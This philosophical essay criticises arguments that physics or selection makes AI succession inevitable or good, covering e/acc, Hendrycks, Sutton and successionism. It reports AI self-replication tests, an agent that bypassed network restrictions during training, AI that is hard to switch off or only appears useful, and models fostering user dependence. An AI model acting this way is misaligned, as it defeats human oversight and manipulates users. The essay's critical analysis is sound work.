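An extreme forest fire can release 50 million watts per metre of its front, so a kilometre of front gives off heat about as fast as all the world's data centres use electricity. Neither the fire nor Lincoln and Joyce's self-copying RNA has any intelligence. If only dissipation mattered, humanity's successor could be a mindless replicator that used up its fuel and died out.

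Intelligence often reduces energy use. Zhu and Zhu cite a 40% cut in data-centre cooling energy from AI control, and they imagine cases in which each joule used for computing prevents ten joules of waste elsewhere. Such a system would lower total dissipation by nine joules for every joule it used. If physics favoured dissipation, this would count against the system.

People might use the saved energy for growth. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. In the ten-to-one case, total energy use would rise only if the savings led to more than nine joules of new activity for each joule of computing. That depends on prices and on what people want, which the laws of thermodynamics don't determine.

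### A brain and a chip

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a modern GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, uses more than 1,000. But a chip may finish a task much sooner than a person, so the energy each uses per task also depends on how long the task takes. A 1,000-watt chip uses as much energy in 72 seconds as a brain uses in an hour. If one such chip did an hour of human work in 10 seconds, it would use about a seventh of the brain's energy. If the same work took eight chips 10 minutes, they would use about 67 times as much energy as the brain.

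The result also depends on which energy uses we count. A brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts including the brain, and a chip needs memory and cooling. Learning takes energy too. Hintze (2026) estimates in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that training one of the smallest models in a current family takes around 10²³ operations. If a 1,000-watt chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that training uses about 69,000 kilowatt-hours, around four times what a 100-watt body uses in 20 years. But developers can copy the trained model as often as they like, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning.

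Zhu and Zhu argue that whole societies matter more than single devices, and that people waste energy on coordination because the number of possible links between them grows roughly with the square of the group's size. A group of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500. But the same arithmetic applies to 1,000 AI agents, so AI would have an advantage only if each link used less energy or the work needed fewer links.

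Even a fair comparison of the energy that AI and people use for each task could not show that physics favours AI. Using less energy per task would help AI in a market, but it would be a disadvantage if physics favoured systems that dissipate more. People also keep using energy after a machine takes over their work. Humanity uses 20 trillion watts, or about 2,400 watts per person, which is more than twice the power of a 1,000-watt chip. Adding machines to a human population would therefore usually dissipate more energy than replacing people with machines, unless people were keeping resources from machines that would use them faster.

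### What keeps an AI system running

A trained model is a file of numbers. Stored on a disk, it persists much as a spore does, using almost no energy. To run, it needs chips, which require electricity, cooling and eventual replacement. People maintain the power stations and the grid, and replace failed parts. The few factories that can make the most advanced chips depend on specialised machines and materials from many countries. Customers and investors pay for all of this, and people at AI companies decide which models to keep running.

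An AI system does not yet form the closed set of constraints that Montévil and Mossio describe, because people supply much of what it depends on. AI has started to produce some of its own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that produced short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic warns that the risk of people losing control might increase if AI systems could build their own successors completely. But writing the software for a new model would not supply the chips or the power to run it.

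Hintze objects that no organism makes everything it needs. Viruses rely on their hosts' machinery to copy themselves, and people need amino acids that their bodies can't make. This is a good reason not to require complete independence before calling something alive. But succession requires more independence than being alive does. A virus that killed all its possible hosts would disappear with them, and an AI that replaced people would have to keep the mines, factories and power stations going without human help. Advanced robots might make that possible one day, but a principle about dissipation gives no reason to expect them.

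### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures some of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of its 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The leading models were better at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

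Outside the laboratory, a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI thought the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of systems available up to mid-2025, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed gave conflicting evidence.

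Anthropic published newer results in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, some stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Smaller models could do many of the steps but struggled to complete them all in sequence. Anthropic expected them to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) adds that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

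Outside experts disagreed about how worrying this was. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University considered the scenario reasonable to study but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

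The results make it much harder to argue that AI cannot copy itself without help. But a model that spread in this way would resemble a parasite more than a self-maintaining species. It would run on devices and electricity that people paid for, and it would eventually die out if they stopped replacing the devices.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

AI could displace people without copying itself or dissipating more energy than they do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems can meet all three even if people do the copying. Companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that few customers want.

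Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI that spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught, the rival's AI has more options. It may therefore make more money, and other companies may copy it. An AI that a business can't easily do without will also tend to outlast one that is simple to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts an AI as selfish even when it helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well.

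He also thinks AI will be fitter than people in almost every respect. Microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons, and a mind running a million times faster than a human's could do 11 days of thinking in one second. This exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, because a language model with 0.6 billion parameters performs roughly a billion operations for each word or part of a word it produces. His comparison of copying speeds is stronger, because copying an AI takes little time, while a new person needs nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing.

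The argument is weakest when it moves from competition among AI products to competition between AI and people. As long as people pay for AI, systems that serve them well have an advantage. Hendrycks replies that an AI may only need to appear useful, and that competition will push companies to hand more decisions to AI until people can't easily take them back. This is plausible, but how far the process goes depends on laws and on how much control companies choose to give up.

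Hendrycks's forecast resembles e/acc's, but he treats it as a danger to avert. He recommends designing AI's motivations carefully, restricting what it can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that unprecedented worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection. His argument is better than the thermodynamic one because we can observe which AI systems spread and why, whereas nobody can use England's formula to calculate the odds of a civilisation.

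### When selection switches evolution off

Hintze's experiments show that self-copying AI might evolve less than Hendrycks expects. Exact copies of a model's file are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. Hintze therefore built tiny networks that copied their own weights (the numbers that determine what a network does) with random mutations, and selected for skill at a simple control task. Average accuracy rose from 50% to no more than 60% and then stalled.

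Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out because mutations damaged the instructions for copying. Twelve survived because they stopped mutating. The same two-character change occurred in all twelve, turning part of the mutation instruction into a comment that the computer ignored. Networks with this change took over because none of their offspring had lethal mutations, and their evolution then stopped.

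Another design avoided this problem by mutating only the part of the program that did the task, and one lineage learned to do it perfectly. But this has not yet worked for large models. Hintze had a 0.6-billion-parameter model train a new model on text the parent had generated, which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. The new model beat chance on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did.

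Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on a path to Darwinian evolution by themselves, though he did not test a model that copies its weights and then trains the copy further. His results do little to weaken Hendrycks's main argument, because companies can keep supplying new variants on purpose.

### What Fisher's theorem says

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord use Fisher's theorem to argue for keeping variation high. Hendrycks cites it too, as a reason to think a varied population of AIs will adapt quickly. The theorem covers less than either use suggests. Fisher isolated the part of the change in average fitness that comes from natural selection acting on inherited differences. For types that copy themselves exactly, the full change is

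dm/dt = Var(f) + average of df/dt

where f is the growth rate of each type, m is the average growth rate, and Var(f) is the variance. The types' shares of the population are the weights in both averages. Fisher's theorem concerns the Var(f) term, which is never negative. The other term covers changes in the types' own growth rates as their surroundings change, and it can be negative.

More variance does not necessarily help, even when the surroundings stay the same. Suppose every firm in an economy grows at 2% a year, then half of the economy switches to a method that produces no growth. The average drops to 1%. The variance is now above zero, so the average starts to rise, by 0.01 percentage points a year at first. But it can never pass 2%, because no firm grows faster than that. Variation leads to lasting improvement only if some new variants are better than the old ones, and the theorem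 doesn't guarantee that any will be.

Selection can also make everyone worse off. Suppose careful firms grow at 4% a year multiplied by the share of the economy that is careful, and careless firms always grow one percentage point faster. When 99% of the economy is careful, average growth is 3.97%. Careless firms gradually take over, and average growth falls to 1%. The variance in growth rates is above zero throughout, but careless firms reduce everyone's growth by more than selection raises the average. In this economy, a rule that kept careless firms out would reduce variance and raise growth.

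The theorem therefore supports experiments that are likely to lead to better methods and whose failures stay small, but not unrestrained variation in a technology whose failures could harm everyone.

### Would unconscious AI lose out?

Jezos and bayeslord claim that "zombie" intelligences, which lack consciousness, would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with their view that enough intelligence produces consciousness. If it does, there will be no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete. If high intelligence can exist without consciousness, they need to explain what advantage consciousness gives.

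Selection can favour consciousness only through its effects. Suppose two AI systems behave identically and use the same energy, but only one is conscious. They would spread equally well. If consciousness took extra computing and improved nothing, the unconscious system would need fewer resources and would tend to spread more. The claim in the *Notes* therefore holds only if consciousness improves performance enough to outweigh any extra resources it uses, and does so better than any unconscious method.

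That may have been true of animals, whose brains had to evolve by small steps from earlier brains. It may not be true of AI, because engineers can use other designs. Thermodynamics doesn't support the claim, because fires dissipate energy without being conscious. Bacteria, which are probably unconscious, have flourished for billions of years.

### Superintelligence as perpetual motion

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, draws the opposite lesson from entropy. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he compares promising superintelligence to car makers in 1925 promising a car that needs no fuel. A footnote limits the comparison to a "superintelligence singularity", which usually means intelligence that improves itself at a runaway pace.

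Lawrence takes his inspiration from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to lower entropy without doing work. One resolution is Landauer's principle, which states that erasing a bit of information releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat. Lawrence has started to build a theory of information from axioms, and he derives a principle equivalent to Landauer's from it. He says the work is far from finished and probably contains mathematical errors.

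His comparison is a fair warning against expecting intelligence to grow without limit or without using energy. It doesn't rule out AI much more capable than people, because no known law limits intelligence to the human level, whereas even a tiny perpetual motion machine would break the second law. At room temperature, Landauer's principle would allow a 1,000-watt chip to erase about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second. If the chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and each erased 1,000 bits, it would run at about a millionth of that limit.

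### What "inevitable" would have to mean

A claim that AI succession is inevitable, such as Sutton's, could mean that it will happen eventually, that it will happen soon, or that it will take a particular form. The argument for eventual succession often relies on there being a lot of time. If the chance of succession were 1% every year, it would be 63% over a century and nearly certain over a thousand years. But if that annual chance halved every 50 years, as institutions for controlling AI improved, the chance of succession ever happening would be only about 51%. A long future makes succession nearly certain only if the annual chance doesn't fall too quickly, and humanity might also die out for some other reason first.

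The timing is at least partly under human control. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause after one of its agents bypassed network restrictions during training. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. But OpenAI also began releasing its most capable model to date in September, Google announced a new model, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

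The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work when it sees a serious danger. But only one company paused, voluntarily, and it planned to resume training once it had better safeguards, so the pauses don't show that the whole industry would stop for decades. Continued competition doesn't show that a lasting agreement is impossible either, because governments have not yet seriously tried to make and enforce one. Hendrycks argues that people who want AI to spread through space have little reason to hurry anyway, because slowing down would lose them at most a few colonised galaxies a year, which is negligible compared with the risk of ruining the whole future.

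Even if highly capable AI were certain to arrive, it might remain under human control, share power with people or replace them. These futures could all use the same amount of energy, in which case a principle that favoured dissipation would not favour any of them over the others.

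## Would being favoured by physics make succession good?

Even if physics did favour AI over people, it would not follow that succession is good. Flu will almost certainly return next winter, but nobody concludes that we ought to spread it. Jezos and bayeslord think that being favoured by physics would give us a reason to help AI, and in their *Notes* they describe e/acc as following the "will of the universe". According to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought it would be wrong to hold it back. His description combines two separate claims, that this step is natural and that it is desirable.

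### Hume's gap and Moore's question

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start to say how things ought to be. Facts alone don't imply a duty, so an argument that ends in one needs a premise about what is good or right. With that premise added, the argument for e/acc is:

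1. Physics favours futures in which matter captures more free energy.
2. We ought to bring about whatever physics favours.
3. Therefore, we ought to bring about futures in which matter captures more free energy.

The conclusion now follows, but no experiment could confirm the second premise, and hardly anyone would accept it in other cases. For example, gravity favours fallen buildings over standing ones, but engineers do nothing wrong by holding buildings up.

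One defender of e/acc has replied online that the aim is to expand life, not to let nature take its course, so a virus that wiped out humanity would be bad. This position is more reasonable, but it replaces the second premise with the claim that expanding life is good, which doesn't depend on England's hypothesis being true.

A few philosophers think some facts do imply duties. John Searle argued in 1964 that if you have promised to pay someone five dollars, it follows that you ought to pay. His critics answered that this works only for people who already accept that promises are binding. Even if Searle was right, his example doesn't help e/acc, because the duty in it comes from a promise, and no one has promised to do what physics favours.

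G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains a separate objection, which applies to defining "good" as "capturing more free energy". Such a definition would avoid Hume's gap by making the extra premise unnecessary. Moore tested definitions of this kind by asking whether something with the property is good. If the definition were correct, asking "This future captures more free energy, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" The first question is sensible, so "good" must mean something else.

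A well-known weakness of the test is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might also turn out to be some natural property. But chemists had evidence that water was H₂O, because its composition explained how it behaved. A supporter of e/acc would need to show that capturing free energy explains why kindness is good and cruelty is bad. That seems hopeless, since a nurse and a torturer can use the same amount of energy in an hour's work.

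### Huxley against the ethics of evolution

The closest precedent for this dispute is a Victorian debate about evolution. Herbert Spencer, the philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", argued that conduct becomes better as it becomes more evolved, because it does more to preserve the lives of individuals, their children and eventually everyone else. He also thought good conduct must produce more pleasure than pain, so his case did not rest on evolution alone.

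In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued against drawing moral guidance from evolution. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, thought moral feelings had probably evolved. But he argued that immoral feelings had evolved too, so evolution supported both equally. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said.

Huxley thought the word "fittest" had misled people because it sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he pointed out, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Under a principle that favours whatever captures the most free energy, the winner would likewise depend on which energy sources were available and what could reach them, and it would not necessarily be wise or kind.

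T. H. Huxley concluded that societies make moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it. In his view, they do this by restraining the strong and trying to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

Some of Huxley's contemporaries thought he had separated people from nature too sharply. Andrew Seth's review, *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, treats this division as one of the lecture's two most important points and reports that another reviewer compared it to St Paul's contrast between nature and grace. The American philosopher John Dewey, in an 1898 article also called *Evolution and Ethics*, argued that Huxley's wording showed he had not given up his earlier view of evolution. For Dewey, a person's surroundings include society, so the people best fitted to them may be those who cooperate.

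Huxley accepted in a note to the lecture that, strictly speaking, moral progress is part of evolution. This makes an appeal to nature less useful, because if everything people do is part of nature, then a treaty against building superhuman AI is as natural as the AI would be. Both would obey the second law, so obedience to physics cannot be a reason to prefer one over the other.

### Opposite duties from the same law

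The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1909, based an ethics on thermodynamics more than a century before e/acc. He turned to social questions after other scientists rejected his attempt to rebuild physics and chemistry around energy (Kim, 2006, *Wilhelm Ostwald (1853-1932)*). As president of a popular movement, he promoted an "energetic imperative" to waste no energy, but use it.

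Ostwald reasoned that usable energy, once dissipated, can never be recovered. He thought all culture was an effort to limit this loss so that people could use the energy. He also claimed to have explained Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that we should act only on principles that could serve as a general law. He argued that unfair acts provoke opposition, which wastes energy.

He applied the rule widely. Kim recounts that he supported artificial languages because irregular natural ones waste effort, and that he wanted to organise industrial labour by its energy efficiency. The sociologist Max Weber attacked this way of thinking in 1909. The argument for fairness is weak because a tyranny that frightened everyone into obedience might waste very little energy on opposition.

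Ostwald's imperative also failed to give him consistent guidance. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he opposed war before 1914 because it wasted energy. During the First World War he defended German nationalism, arguing that the German state was the most efficient and least wasteful form of society. He had changed his view of which activities were worth the energy, though the second law had stayed the same.

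In *The Matter of Evil* (2023), the philosopher Drew Dalton argues from entropy that everything is bound to break down and that living things survive only by consuming and destroying others. He therefore sees existence itself as evil and thinks our duty is to resist it, above all by relieving suffering.

Ostwald, Dalton, and e/acc founders Jezos and bayeslord all accept the second law, but Ostwald wanted to save energy, Dalton wants to resist the way the universe works, and Jezos and bayeslord want to speed it up. Measuring entropy could not show which of them is right.

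### If succession is certain, why help?

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton has called AI succession inevitable and has also said that we should not resist it. These claims are in tension. If succession will happen whatever anyone does, resisting it and helping it are both pointless. If helping makes succession more likely, then it was not certain, and resisting might make it less likely.

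The benefit of helping to bring an outcome about is

(p₁ − p₀) × V

where p₁ is the chance of the outcome with our help, p₀ is the chance without it, and V is how good the outcome would be compared with the alternative. If succession is certain, both chances are 1 and the benefit is zero. If help raises the chance from 60% to 61%, the benefit is a hundredth of V, and it is a harm if V is negative. Verdon largely avoids this problem because he claims only that physics makes growth more likely, but he still needs V to be positive.

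Sutton's best reply is that effort can change when or how an inevitable event happens. Everyone dies, yet medicine is worthwhile because it affects when we die and how much we suffer. The reply is correct, but doctors use this influence to delay death. Bringing succession forward by ten years would give the successors ten more years in charge and people ten fewer, and we could call that an improvement only if we judged the successors' years to be worth more. Similarly, if two possible successors used the same amount of energy but only one was conscious, we would need a view about the value of consciousness to choose between them.

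A related argument is that someone else will build the technology anyway. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil as saying that our only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. If a rival would reach the same point six months later, a developer's decision to stop or carry on changes when the technology arrives by only six months. The argument therefore reduces the credit for building it as much as the blame. It also treats rivals' plans as fixed, although some rivals might slow down if others did.

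### The case for a worthy successor

Successionists have a much better argument that doesn't depend on physics. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella runs events about a "Worthy Successor". In a 2025 report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article from May 2026, describes a later event in New York where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

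The strongest form of the argument starts from the idea that a being matters morally because of what it can experience, regardless of its species or what its body is made of. AI minds might one day have richer experiences than ours, with less pain, and might treat one another better than people do. If so, a future full of them could be better than a human one. Preferring humans just for being human would then be a bias like racism, which people also once defended as natural loyalty.

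To answer this argument by saying that machines aren't biological, we would have to explain why living cells matter in themselves. One recent essay against successionism instead argues that people may protect themselves and their descendants without proving that the result is best for the universe. A critic of the essay replied that AI developers, and eventually AI systems, could claim the same freedom. Permission to pursue one's own goals doesn't settle what happens when they conflict with someone else's.

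A better answer to the charge of bias is that people can be loyal to humanity without believing humans are superior. Parents may save their own child first without thinking that other children matter less. Such loyalty would not justify cruelty to conscious machines, but it does allow people to refuse to give up their own lives and their children's for the sake of better minds.

The argument also supports creating AI minds more strongly than it supports replacing people. Suppose AIs had 99% of the universe's resources and people kept 1%. Taking the people's share would let the AIs expand by only about 1%, so removing humanity would add little value even if every AI life were highly valuable. The case for replacement also depends on whether creating happy new minds can make up for killing or displacing people who already exist, and many philosophers think it cannot.

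Another argument for building AI is that if people are likely to find some technology that destroys them anyway, AI might at least leave something intelligent behind. This would be a good reason to build it if the danger without AI were high and hard to reduce, and if the surviving AI had experiences worth preserving. But AI could increase the danger to people, and working to prevent other disasters might save both people and the chance to build better AI later.

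### Which successor would be worthy?

Successionists need to say what would make an AI a worthy successor, and scientific measures are poor candidates. The essay against successionism describes the worlds that would maximise each measure. Complexity, in one standard definition, is greatest when everything is random noise, entropy when everything is a thin, spread-out gas, and negative entropy when everything is at absolute zero and nothing moves. Hardly anyone would choose these worlds, so none of the measures can be all that we value.

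Faggella's term for what he wants to see grow is "potentia". One of his defenders interprets it as life growing more varied in a way that respects individuals, rather than as a quantity to maximise. That version is more attractive, but respect for individuals would also count against replacing people who don't want to be replaced.

The essay also compares successionists to someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more plant-like. A reader objected that this was unfair, because a better forest could have giant climbable trees, more kinds of animals and no mosquitoes. The objection is a good one, because change can improve things we love. But the reader would also have kept some ordinary forests, because variety is valuable. The same reasoning about minds again favours adding AIs to the world over replacing people with them.

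We also cannot yet tell whether an AI is conscious. If there were a 50% chance that the successors felt nothing, replacing humanity would carry the same chance of leaving a world in which nobody felt anything. A world with both people and AIs would avoid that risk. But if AIs are conscious, keeping them under human control might cause suffering on an enormous scale. That possibility is a strong reason to study AI experience and to be careful about creating minds that might suffer, but it isn't a reason to remove people, who we already know are conscious.

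Consent is another problem. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* observes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. It adds that replacing humanity would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here, but this argument is weaker because we rightly ignore many things they wanted. Successionists could reply that every generation gives way to the next without a vote, but older people normally live out their lives and play a large part in raising their successors.

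Succession could conceivably be voluntary. One critic of the essay imagines people who come to admire a future AI so much that they choose it as their descendant instead of having children. If they chose freely, and others remained free to have children, the objection from consent would be much weaker. It would then matter whether the AI had manipulated them, since an AI can be good at winning people over without being morally wise. Kulveit warns that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights.

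The largest gap in the successionist case is between showing that a good successor is possible and showing that the one we are likely to get will be good. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then relying on the much stronger claim that whatever arrives if we do nothing will be good. Competition between companies could produce an AI that is profitable and hard to switch off but neither conscious nor kind. Faggella seems to accept a distinction like this, since NonZero Newsletter (2026) lists "succession scenarios to avoid" among the topics of his conversation with the writer Robert Wright.

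Kulveit proposes making people wiser, individually and together, before deciding on any handover. One reader thought this conceded too much, because many successionists say only that AI will probably take over one day and that we should prepare. The reader also doubted that unused human potential is the main reason people object to being replaced, since most would want their descendants to continue even if humans could never become smarter.

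### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit mainly examines why people find successionism attractive, whether or not its claims are true. He describes a conflict among people who know the arguments that AI could be disastrous but are helping to build it and want to think of themselves as good. Other people may feel sad about becoming obsolete, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, or struggle to reconcile the danger with their belief that technology usually makes life better.

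An idea that removes this discomfort has an advantage over one that doesn't, whether or not it is true. Successionism can let builders who might be endangering humanity see themselves as heroes helping the universe reach its next stage. Kulveit thinks people assemble such ideologies from existing material, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against prejudice, the idea that AIs are our children, and claims about inevitable progress. He quotes the e/acc *Notes* as an example of how weak arguments can sound profound when they address confusing questions about value.

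But explaining why a belief spreads does not refute it, since a person may believe something because it is comforting and still be right. One commenter, whom other readers identify as the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that a similar essay could explain belief in AI safety. Another reader, who considers disaster very likely, wondered whether this belief might be comforting too, because further bad news hurts less and the reader's own failures would probably not decide the outcome.

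Kulveit answered that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, and that ethics is so hard that people can find impressive reasons for nearly any view. This is some reason to distrust the confidence of successionists who work on AI, though not to dismiss their arguments. He also says he considers successionism false and dangerous, and he lists brief counter-arguments in an appendix.

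Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest among people closest to AI development, so his account predicts that successionism is more common among them. Finding this would not be enough to confirm it, because people who already welcome succession may be more likely to take such jobs. A better test would survey people before they join an AI company and again a few years later. If Kulveit is right, those who worked on making AI more powerful should move towards successionism more than similar people who took other jobs.
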